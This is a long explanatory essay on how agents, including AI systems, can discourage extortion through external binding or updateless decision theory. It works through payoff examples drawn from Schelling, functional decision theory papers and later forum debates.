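# Updateless reasoning and external binding as ways for AI agents to resist threats

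## Threats, tied hands and updateless choice

Updateless reasoning and external binding are two ways an agent, human or artificial, might discourage threats against itself. A threat can work only if the target might give in, so people have little reason to threaten an agent they know will refuse. How can an agent become reliable at refusing, and how can others know that it will refuse?

One old, practical answer is for the agent, or whoever is responsible for it, to make sure in advance that it cannot pay, or that it would be much worse off if it did. For example, a court could freeze the money. This is called external binding because it works from outside the agent's own reasoning. The other answer comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. Some decision theorists hold that an agent will refuse to pay, even without external binding, if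 it settles on a whole policy before it observes anything and then follows it.

### Alice and Bob

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
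|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would gain Alice nothing and cost her $500. If she is still free to choose at that point, she won't press it, and Bob can ignore her threat if he understands this. For the threat to work, she has to commit herself in advance, for instance by wiring the button to go off at midnight unless the money has arrived. If she can do that and Bob believes it, he has to choose between $9,000 and nothing.

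Once Alice has committed to her threat, a refusal is certain to cost her $500. If p is her estimate of the probability that Bob will pay, threatening him changes her expected wealth by 1,000p − 500(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 1/3. If she thinks Bob is as likely to pay as not, she expects to gain $250. At a one-in-five chance, she expects to lose $200 and does better not to threaten him.

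The one-third threshold is specific to these numbers. In general, a committed threatener who demands d and would lose c by carrying out the threat needs p to exceed c/(c + d). If Alice demanded $5,000, she would need Bob to pay more than one time in eleven, and Bob would still be better off paying than losing everything. Retaliation raises the threshold. Baumann considers giving Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, a refusal costs Alice $2,500, and she needs him to pay more than five times in seven. These calculations leave out the cost of making a threat and what onlookers may learn about both parties from the outcome.

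### What counts as a threat

Here, a threat is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other party meets a demand, when carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than if they had never made it. Alice's threat fits this definition because she has $9,500 after pressing the button and would have had $10,000 if she had kept quiet.

Ordinary speech uses the word "threat" more widely. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) says that the distinctive feature of a threat is that the threatener promises to do something he would plainly prefer not to do if it came to that. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. If he 
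says that he will call the police, Schelling suggests calling this a warning, because he has every reason to call them anyway.

Eviction for unpaid rent, like the police example, usually isn't a threat. A landlord who evicts a tenant in arrears can let the apartment to someone who pays, so he would evict even if he couldn't announce it beforehand. An agent that counted this as a threat and refused all threats would lose its home. But eviction is expensive. Garboden and Rosen (2019) interviewed 127 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Dallas and Cleveland, and found that they avoid evictions and rely on the threat of eviction instead. If evicting would leave the landlord worse off than letting the tenant stay, an eviction notice does meet the definition of a threat.

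The case is harder if Alice wires up the button before she writes to Bob. By the time she writes, the button will go off whether she likes it or not, and her letter gives Bob true and useful information. Schelling noticed that when the commitment comes before the message, the message amounts to a warning. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, avoids this result by asking whether the harmful act would have happened if nobody could make the threat. Alice would never have wired up the button if she had had no way of telling Bob about it, so her letter is still a threat, however early she committed herself. The definition above gives the same result, since it compares the outcome with never having threatened at all. This matters because, if committing early could turn a threat into a warning, a policy of refusing threats and heeding warnings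 would protect nobody from a threatener who planned ahead.

Payoffs alone do not distinguish extortion from trade. Bob's $1,000 averts a joint loss of $10,500, and both he and Alice prefer payment to the button, much as a buyer and a seller both prefer a sale to no sale. Baumann distinguishes the two by their consequences, since a reputation for giving in attracts more threats and a reputation for fair bargaining attracts more offers. He defines extortion by comparison with a "default option", roughly what the other party would have done if simply pursuing their own interests, but admits that this notion is vague. On a strict reading, a law that punishes bystanders for failing to help in an emergency extorts help from anyone selfish enough not to give it. Most of the arguments about refusal concern clear cases of extortion, such as Alice's button.

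### Losing an option on purpose

In a conflict, Bob can gain by giving up options, money at hand or freedom to respond, although having more of these would seem to help, or at least do no harm. Schelling's best-known contribution was to show why. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, uses the sale of a house to show how a bargainer can gain by binding himself. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. If the buyer merely insists that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 really would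 be his limit. A seller who sees the bet, and who has not already bound himself to a higher price, must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A target of threats can use the same method, and Schelling mentions at least three devices that would suit Bob.

He can have his assets frozen. Schelling lists having one's assets legally impounded as a way to evade extortion, along with breaking the hand one uses to sign checks. If a court has frozen Bob's account and Alice knows it, then p is zero and a threat would cost her $500 for no return. But Bob can't spend the money on anything else either. A milder option is to require several signatures on every check, so that no one person can be frightened into handing over the money.

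He can send a delegate who has no authority to pay. Schelling argues that a negotiator's strength often lies in an evident inability to concede, and he doubts negotiators' usual claim that they need complete flexibility. In his essay, the house buyer becomes an agent whose board of directors has authorized no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. But Alice may bypass the delegate and write to whoever gave him his instructions. Schelling observes that most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to other people, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or have less reason to give way.

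The law can forbid payment. Schelling's example is an old English statute that made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The statute makes sense as a way to deprive pirates of income, though it looks cruel to the victims, who suffer the pirates and then risk prosecution. Unlike a freeze, a ban leaves payment possible and only adds a penalty. Bob saves $9,000 by paying a committed Alice, so the ban changes what he does only if the penalty he expects, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out, is greater than $9,000. Schelling also suggested a law that would immediately confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper had nobody to collect from, though he called the idea perhaps impractical.

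If Bob has tied his hands and Alice still makes the threat and carries it out, he loses $10,000 when he could have lost only $1,000. All three devices carry this risk, so they are worth having only if they make the threat unlikely enough.

### Causal and updateless choice

Why would Bob need a court order to do something he can do by saying no? The answer depends on how he makes decisions.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, given what one now knows. Choosing an act for any other reason seems bizarre at first sight. Suppose Bob follows CDT and has received Alice's letter. She has already sent it, and nothing he does now can change that. If he thinks she will press the button with probability q, refusing costs him $10,000q in expectation and paying costs him $1,000, so he pays whenever q is above one in ten. Baumann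 concludes more generally that a CDT agent gives in to threats that are credible enough.

CDT Bob does not always give in. Future threats are among the causal consequences of paying Alice, so if other extortionists are watching, paying her may end up costing him far more than $1,000. He can then refuse for the sake of his reputation. He loses this reason to refuse when the encounter is a one-off or when nobody will hear of it.

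In that situation, before any letter comes, CDT Bob can see that he will probably receive no letter if he is bound to refuse and is known to be bound, so he would be glad to bind himself. Once a letter has come, he wants to pay. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the same point about a similar case of blackmail, in which CDT agents would pay for the chance to commit themselves to refusing. External binding holds such an agent to what it wanted before the threat, even if it wants something different afterwards.

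An updateless agent has no such gap to close. Decision theorists usually explain the idea with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the player for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, he works out whether she would have paid on heads and, if so, gives her $1,000. The player knows all this, trusts the stranger, and will never meet him again. The coin lands heads, and she must decide whether to pay.

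A player who follows CDT keeps her money, because the coin landed heads and paying would now only lose her $100. But suppose someone had asked her the evening before which policy she wanted to follow, where a policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does for every observation it might make. Paying on heads means losing $100 half the time and receiving $1,000 the other half, which is worth $450 in expectation, while refusing is worth nothing. She would therefore have signed a contract that evening obliging her to pay, but without one she refuses the next day.

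An updateless agent pays with or without a contract. It follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior beliefs, even after learning which situation it is in. Despite the name, it does update its beliefs. Once it learns that the coin landed heads, it would bet on heads at any odds, but it does not re-rank its policies using that information.

The $450 figure is correct only if the stranger never misjudges her. If he judges correctly with probability r, a policy of paying is worth 500r − 50 and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − r), since he will sometimes reward a refuser by mistake. Paying is worth more only if r is above 0.55. So the updateless player's advantage depends on other people's ability to tell what she would do, as does the advantage of a target who refuses threats.

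Many people find it absurd to knowingly hand over $100 for nothing. For cases of this type, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. They add that relying on ad hoc commitments takes foresight and resources that an agent may not have. Some causal decision theorists reply that there is no inconsistency, because it is rational to sign the contract the evening before and also rational to keep the $100 the next day if there was no contract. Almost the same dispute arises over threats. A target who has just read a threat is in the same position as the player who has just seen heads. Refusing looks like pure loss, although a policy of refusing might have prevented the threat.

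### Functional decision theory

Much of the writing on refusal concerns functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to CDT. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's, so she defects for the extra $1,000. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that her decision process will reach the same conclusion in both rooms, so she cooperates and leaves with $1,000,000.

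*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows most clearly how this relates to updatelessness. It separates FDT into two ingredients. The first is updatelessness. In the paper's notation, a CDT agent maximizes E[U | do(act), observation], the expected utility of intervening on its act given what it has seen, while an FDT agent maximizes E[U | do(policy)], intervening on its whole policy without conditioning on the observation. The second is a "logical" notion of causation, on which a change in one's decision procedure changes the output of every copy of it, including copies one has no physical contact with.

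In the twin case, an updateless agent that thinks of causation in the ordinary physical way still defects, because nothing it does can affect the twin in the other room. But when someone makes a forecast by examining the agent itself, the agent's disposition physically causes the forecast, and MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless agents then choose alike whether they use the physical notion of causation or FDT's. Alice makes this kind of forecast if she sizes Bob up before writing to him. The case for refusing threats like hers therefore rests mostly on the updateless half of FDT, and one can find it persuasive without accepting everything FDT's defenders believe about logic and causation.

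That is fortunate, because the logical half is unfinished. Nobody has a method for determining from observation and experiment which things in the world depend on the output of a given decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. The terminology is also unsettled. Wei Dai's "updateless decision theory" of 2009 is a forerunner of FDT, and MacDermott and colleagues judge the two hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, though both seem meant to track the same kind of dependence.

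### Following through and being seen to

A freeze on Bob's account makes him refuse when the letter comes, and it lets Alice find out beforehand that he will. Either effect can exist without the other.

Suppose Bob secretly has his account frozen so that he cannot pay. Alice still puts the chance that he pays at 80 percent and expects to gain $700, so she commits herself to carrying out the threat and sends it. She ends with $9,500 and Bob ends with nothing. If his account had not been frozen, he would have paid and kept $9,000, so the secret binding leaves him $9,000 worse off than no binding. Schelling said that a house buyer's commitment needlessly surrenders flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it, but the target of a threat can also lose what the threat puts at risk.

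If Bob would pay under pressure but everyone believes he never would, Alice leaves him alone. He keeps his $10,000, and his money stays free for other uses. He has a kind of visibility without follow-through, which works very well until someone threatens him anyway.

An agent needs more than an announcement to convince others that it is bound, because even people who always pay when threatened can announce that they never do. Schelling insists that a party must convey evidence of its commitment, and that some channels cannot convey it. For example, one can mail a signed check but cannot show over the telephone that the signature on a check is real. He applies the same idea to soldiers facing a riot. Besides being impossible to intimidate, they should avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so that the crowd can tell its messages are not getting through. If the crowd believes the messages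 are getting through, it may make its threats anyway and then feel obliged to carry them out.

According to Schelling's essay, the time to show obstinacy is before the threatener has committed himself. Once he has, being out of town when his messenger arrives does no good. A court order is well suited to showing obstinacy early, since it can stand in a public register for years before Alice thinks of Bob.

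An updateless Bob needs no court order to follow through on his refusal, because refusing is part of the policy he rates highest. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore hold that such agents do not need binding commitments. However, Alice cannot look up his reasoning in a register. If Bob is a person, she has to judge by his record and his word. If Bob is an AI system, she may have more to go on, because other agents can copy or inspect source code and model weights, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. But being able to inspect a system is not yet enough to tell whether it would pay.

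## The case that an updateless agent needs no binding

Suppose Alice can tell with certainty what Bob would do if he received her letter. Nobody can do this, but assuming it gives the simplest version of the argument that Bob doesn't need a court order.

### Bob's two policies

The amounts stay the same, and Alice again wires up the button before she writes to Bob. The threat earns her $1,000 if he pays and loses her $500 if he refuses, so she sends the letter only if she expects him to pay.

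Bob has something to decide only if a letter comes. Leaving aside policies of paying some of the time, he has two to choose between:

- **Pay if a letter comes.** Alice foresees this and writes to him. Bob pays and ends with $9,000.
- **Refuse if a letter comes.** Alice foresees this and doesn't write. Bob ends with $10,000.

Refusing is worth $1,000 more, so an updateless Bob adopts that policy. CDT Bob ranks the policies the same way, but only until a letter comes. The table shows what Bob would end up with in each of the four combinations of Alice's action and his policy.

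| | Bob would pay | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens | $9,000 | $0 (cannot happen) |
| Alice leaves him alone | $10,000 (cannot happen) | $10,000 |

Two of the combinations cannot happen, because Alice always threatens people who would pay and never threatens people who would refuse. Once CDT Bob has the letter, he takes the threat as given and looks only at the top row. Paying leaves him $9,000 and refusing leaves him nothing, so he pays. Alice sent the letter because she knew he would reason this way.

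Updateless Bob compares the two combinations that can happen. He ranks policies by the beliefs he held before the letter arrived, so reading it doesn't make him drop the bottom row. By those beliefs, refusing is worth $10,000 and paying is worth $9,000, so he would refuse, and Alice never writes to him.

Bob couldn't do even better by planning to refuse and then paying if a letter somehow arrived. Alice predicts what he would actually do on receiving a letter, so if he would pay, she will foresee it and write to him.

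### Blackmail cases in the literature

Decision theorists have published several blackmail cases that make this point or seem to, and not all of them involve a threat.

In the Counterfactual Blackmail problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), an AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains the system's source code and can predict from it exactly how the system will respond. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both parties at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very cautious and will release it only if quite sure that the system will pay. This is extortion, because carrying out the threat would leave the researcher far worse off than never making it, and it has the same structure as Alice's button.

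A system that follows CDT reasons that it would have preferred no virus, but now that the virus is out, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. It pays, and the researcher, who can see from the code that it would, releases the virus. A system that would refuse never faces the virus. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if someone who follows CDT were choosing in advance which kind of system to build for this situation, they would build the one that refuses, which doesn't follow CDT.

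Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, which they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has incriminating information about herself and her target, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can start a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay. A CDT agent pays, and so does an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which says to choose the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. Fiona, the FDT agent in the paper, refuses to pay.

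The paper also considers a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09 percent of the time, a policy of refusing costs Fiona $900 on average, while paying costs her $1,000. Fiona therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate were 0.11 percent, refusing would cost her $1,100 on average and she would pay. (The paper prints 0.011 percent, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) So Fiona has no rule against paying blackmailers, and refuses when that policy costs her less on average.

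Other cases are called blackmail although they involve no threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, the same kind of trading system believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the system would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

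An EDT agent pays, because among systems that receive the message, those that pay have no scandal. But paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal, and the researcher will do nothing to a system that refuses. On these figures, a policy of paying costs about $100.2 million on average, compared with $600,000 for refusing.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2017) uses a version with termites, known as XOR Blackmail. A homeowner may have an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000, and the letter asks her for $1,000. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, since paying won't get rid of termites. The case is a problem for EDT, but it gives no reason to prefer an updateless agent to a CDT agent. Only cases with a real threat, such as Counterfactual Blackmail and Mechanical Blackmail, give such a reason.

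### With the letter in hand

Many people accept the ranking of policies but still think it absurd to refuse once the threat has arrived. One critic is Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and thinks their account is wrong, as he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An anonymous correspondent raised a version of the worry with Soares, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares worked on these questions, published the exchange as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). The correspondent suggests that the best strategy at the outset is never to pay, but that once a letter has come, the best strategy is to pay.

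Soares replies that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions." He means that someone who writes a program to pick the best option writes it so that picking a worse one would be a contradiction. In his example, an agent choosing between $1 and $100 believes that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has hit her brain and reversed her decision, in which case she will also need a $1,000 hospital visit. An EDT agent treats taking the $100 as a sign of brain damage, so she takes the $1. A CDT agent takes the $100, which shows that the belief was false, because the way she chooses makes the bad situation impossible.

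On Soares's view, an FDT agent who refuses to pay is doing the same thing. She acts as though she might be in the scenario a predictor imagines when working out how she would respond, even though it cannot really occur. By refusing in that scenario, she ensures that it never becomes real.

Soares makes this argument about XOR Blackmail, where it is easier to make because paying does nothing about the termites. In Bob's case, once Alice has wired up the button, paying $1,000 saves him from losing $10,000. The argument for refusing real extortion therefore depends entirely on the claim that refusing makes the situation impossible.

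In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is facing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. Heighn makes a similar argument in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, replying to omnizoid, a blogger who calls FDT crazy. In omnizoid's example, a blackmailer demands $1 and will otherwise publish the target's worst secrets, a harm that Heighn values at $1,000,000. The blackmailer almost never threatens people who would refuse, and does so only once in a googol cases (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Omnizoid thinks anyone who has received the threat should obviously pay. Heighn answers that the target first makes the decision in the blackmailer's head, at the moment of prediction, and that refusing there almost always prevents the threat. Refusing therefore carries a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000, which is much better than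 almost certainly losing $1.

The argument is stronger without the idea that Bob might be deciding inside the blackmailer's head. If Alice predicts Bob by running a detailed simulation of him, perhaps he can't tell whether he is the simulation. If she predicts him only from having known him for years, there is no simulation, and Bob can be sure he is real when he reads the letter. He still has the original reason to refuse, that refusing was the better policy by the beliefs he started with. That reason won't persuade anyone who thinks beliefs from before the letter should no longer decide the matter, whether or not there is a simulation.

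### Why binding would add nothing

Suppose a court order freezing Bob's account costs $200 in fees, and Alice can see the order. If Bob would refuse anyway, what could the order do for him?

| | Without the order | With the order |
|---|---|---|
| CDT Bob | $9,000 | $9,800 |
| Updateless Bob | $10,000 | $9,800 |

CDT Bob gains $800 from the order after paying the $200 fee, and he would pay any fee below $1,000 to get it. Updateless Bob loses the $200 and gets nothing.

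Let V(π) be the value of a policy π by the agent's prior beliefs, and let π\* be the policy with the highest V. A device that binds the agent in advance holds it to some policy and reduces the agent's payoff by k. At best, it holds the agent to π\*, which is then worth V(π\*) − k. An updateless agent follows π\* without the device and gets V(π\*). Binding therefore leaves it at least k worse off, as long as other people can read its policy just as well without the device, which perfect prediction guarantees.

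Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use, and they treat this as a test. CDT fails it because a CDT agent who foresees blackmail wants to stop following CDT before the blackmail comes. Even after the blackmail letter arrives, Fiona, who follows FDT, doesn't want to switch to CDT for long enough to pay, because she reasons that agents who would switch get more letters. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, FDT endorses its own use in every problem they consider fair.

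They also point out that an EDT agent will sometimes pay not to learn something, because it can foresee that learning it will lead to a worse result. Similarly, CDT Bob would pay to have all his letters burned unread if Alice knew about it, because she would then have no reason to write. An updateless Bob can safely read his letters, because doing so won't change his policy.

A CDT agent could try to get the same benefits by making one mental commitment that covers every future case. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this. (LessWrong is an online forum whose members developed much of the thinking behind FDT.) The post argues that everyone agrees a person who expects blackmail should commit to refusing if they can, so they should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It claims that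 such a person makes the same choices as an FDT agent without having to believe that refusing is rational at the moment of refusal. It compares this to deciding in the evening to get up early and then doing it. On this view, updatelessness is a kind of binding inside the agent that needs no court or third party. The post leaves it as an empirical question whether a human could keep such a commitment when the stakes are life and death.

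Soares and Fallenstein show that a one-off change of this kind can come too late. In their Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher copies the trading system's original code before the system gets a chance to modify itself. The researcher uses that copy to predict how the system will modify itself, and decides whether to release the virus based on the prediction.

If the system follows CDT, it reasons that it can't now affect what the researcher reads in the old copy. If the researcher will conclude that the system pays, the virus is coming anyway, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. So the system declines to modify itself, and the researcher can foresee that too. On one way of setting up the problem, the system would even pay $49 million to stop somebody else from modifying it.

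Choosing whole policies is not enough to escape this trap. Soares and Fallenstein find that an updateless agent with an ordinary physical notion of causation refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail. An agent refuses there only if it treats its present choice as determining what the researcher finds in the old code, which requires FDT's logical notion of causation. According to the forum post, people can mostly ignore this problem because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. An AI system has less reason to be confident of this if others may have copies of its earlier versions.

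### Topper's simulation

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls what FDT agents gain by not needing to bind themselves "costless commitment." An FDT agent facing an accurate predictor considers its own decision process as transparent as a public commitment, and acts accordingly. Topper adds that costless commitment works better the more predictive power the other party has.

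He also draws a comparison with reputation, which gives CDT Bob a reason to refuse only when later extortionists may hear of it. If Alice can partly see what Bob is planning, his plans already affect his reputation with her. Bob therefore has a reason to be a refuser even if he will meet her only once and nobody else will hear of it.

To test FDT against rival decision theories, Topper wrote a computer simulation of natural selection in which agents play a game many times. In each generation, the program copies 1 percent of them, favoring high scorers, and removes another 1 percent, favoring low scorers. It also gives 0.1 percent of the population a new type at random.

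The first game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each, and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 begins with equal numbers of agents who always cooperate, agents who always defect and FDT agents. The defectors stand in for CDT agents, who would defect in this game whatever they knew about their opponent. Each player receives a signal of the other's type, which is correct 90 percent of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if the signal indicates another FDT agent and defects otherwise.

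In the first generation, the expected score per game was 6.8 points for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also won when defectors began with a large majority, but only because random mutation kept producing new FDT agents. Without mutation, defectors kept their lead of about nine to one. When the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, FDT agents did best by defecting against everyone, and they scored no better than the defectors. At around 65 percent, they began to take over.

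Topper's second game is closer to Bob's situation. An agent sees two open boxes. One always holds a small prize. The other holds a large prize if a predictor expects the agent to leave the small prize when it sees both boxes full. CDT agents take every prize they see, so they usually find the large prize missing. FDT agents leave the small prize and usually get the large one. With prizes of 1,000 and 10,000 points and a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time, FDT agents took over so fast that starting with an all-CDT population made no difference.

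Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, with the accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was about 69 percent. It makes sense that they didn't always win, because leaving the small prize behind is worthwhile only if the accuracy is above H/(2H − L), where H is the large prize and L is the small one. This threshold is about 53 percent for prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, but it approaches 100 percent as the prizes become equal. Below it, FDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do.

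In the third game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78 percent FDT and 22 percent CDT, although Topper concedes that his CDT agents modeled one another rather shallowly.

None of these games contains a threat. The second comes closest, because the agent profits from being disposed to give something up later, even though doing so will then seem to gain it nothing. But the predictor in that game has nothing at stake, whereas Alice does and might change her methods if too many people refused her. The simulation also makes prediction easy, because the program provides signals of fixed accuracy that no agent can fake. Real targets who would pay have good reason to pretend they would refuse.

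The comparison between decision theories also has two gaps. First, an agent with no decision theory at all, just a built-in habit of leaving the small prize, would have done as well as the FDT agents when the predictor was 99 percent accurate. So the results favor a kind of behavior, and updateless reasoning is only one way to produce it. Second, Topper never gave his CDT agents the chance to buy a commitment. With a cheap and visible one, they would have made up most of the difference. The simulation is decent evidence that dispositions of this kind pay off when others can predict them moderately well, but it didn't compare updateless choice with external binding.

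### What the argument assumes

The derivation works only if Alice predicts well. If she can't tell refusers from payers at all, Bob's policy doesn't affect whether she writes to him. It only affects what happens after a letter arrives, and then he does better by paying. Most real threateners will be somewhere between this and perfect accuracy.

Alice must also act on what she predicts. Suppose she writes to everyone, whatever she expects them to do, perhaps because she committed to this before thinking about her targets. Then a policy of refusing leaves Bob with nothing and a policy of paying leaves him with $9,000, so an updateless Bob pays. Heighn accepts that in omnizoid's example, an FDT agent hands over the dollar if the blackmailer threatens everyone regardless. An updateless agent therefore refuses a threat only when it believes that a policy of refusing such threats makes them rare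 enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the problem is fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the situation at hand. If Alice hated updateless reasoners and pressed her button on every one she found, whether or not they paid, Bob's way of deciding would hurt him. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one can invent a similar persecutor for any decision theory. That seems right, but they admit they have no formal definition of fairness, so the exact scope of their claim is unclear.

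Finally, Bob's prior beliefs have to be sound, and an updateless agent relies on them more than other agents do. His policy can depend on the letter he receives. He might refuse people who have studied him closely and pay people who send the same letter to the whole town. As Soares and Fallenstein note, an agent that chooses policies can always act as if it were responding to everything it has observed. But Bob ranks policies using the beliefs he held before he opened the envelope about how likely each kind of threatener is.

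Suppose Bob starts out nearly certain that anyone who might threaten him would predict him perfectly and leave refusers alone. He adopts a policy of refusing, and then Alice's letter arrives. A perfect predictor who leaves refusers alone would never have sent it, so Alice must be some other kind of threatener. Bob can work this out, but if his policy makes no exception for her, he refuses anyway and loses his $10,000.

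## Conceding some of the time without inviting threats

If Bob always refuses and a letter reaches him anyway, he loses everything he has. He can reduce that loss on average by paying some of the time, as long as he pays too rarely for threats to be worth making.

The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) that a negotiator should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than under a fair one. He later restated this as a rule about probabilities, and Samin applied that rule to threats in general in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024).

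### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair. If proposers know she will accept any offer, they will offer her $1. But if she refuses everything below $5, she gets nothing from a proposer who honestly believes that $4.99 is fair.

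Yudkowsky's responder accepts low offers with a probability just small enough that the proposer expects more from a fair offer. If the proposer offers $4 of the $10, he keeps $6 if she accepts, so she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. He then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount he would be certain to get from a fair offer. The responder expects about $3.33, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused. In general, she accepts a low offer of x dollars with a probability just under 5/(10 − x).

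*Ultimatum game*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, gives acceptance rates from an experiment with human players. The table shows these rates alongside the rule.

| Offer | Rule accepts just under | Humans accepted | Proposer's average gain from humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People also refuse more often as offers get worse, but at much higher rates than the rule requires. The Arbital page suggests that this may make sense if some responders accept low offers too readily. Suppose most people accept an offer of $3 with 70 percent probability, giving the proposer $4.90 on average, while a few accept it with 90 percent probability, giving the proposer $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart and more than one in 14 responders is in the second group, offering $3 earns more than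 offering $5. The other responders then have to refuse more often to keep the low offer from being more profitable.

### Samin's game of Chicken

Two drivers head toward each other. If only one swerves, she loses 1 point and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses points. If neither swerves, each loses 100. Samin takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 points to each driver on average.

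If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects 5p − 100(1 − p) points. That is less than the 2 points expected from agreeing to the coin toss as long as p is below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent. So Samin's driver swerves 97 percent of the time, which leaves the committed driver expecting 1.85 points. Samin's driver expects to lose about 4 points, compared with 100 if he never swerved.

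Both games fit Alice's threshold, c/(c + d), where c is the cost of carrying out the threat and d the gain if it works. The only addition is v, what the threatener would get by not threatening at all. Threatening doesn't pay if

p < (c + v)/(c + d).

In the ultimatum game, c is 0, v is 5 and d is 6. In Chicken, c is 100, so the target can concede nearly every time without inviting threats, because the prospect of a crash is almost enough by itself to deter the other driver from committing.

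### Bob's odds

Alice gains nothing by leaving Bob alone, so v is zero and her threshold is still one third. Suppose Bob pays with probability 33 percent. Threatening him then changes Alice's expected wealth by $330 − $335 = −$5, so she does better not to write. If she writes anyway, Bob expects to lose 0.33 × $1,000 + 0.67 × $10,000 = $7,030. His expected loss falls toward $7,000 as his probability of paying approaches one third, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

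Against a perfect predictor, Bob gains nothing from this refinement. But if there is a 1 percent chance that a letter comes by mistake, always refusing costs him $100 on average, while paying a third of the time costs him about $70.

How much Bob saves depends on what carrying out the threat would cost Alice. If pressing the button cost her $10,000, he could pay up to 91 percent of the time, and at that rate his expected loss from a stray letter would be only about $1,800. If it cost her $10, he could pay only 1 percent of the time, which would save him little compared with always refusing. If she demanded $5,000 and he paid at his limit of one time in eleven, his expected loss would still be about $9,500. Samin's 97 percent is therefore a poor guide to threats that are cheap to carry out.

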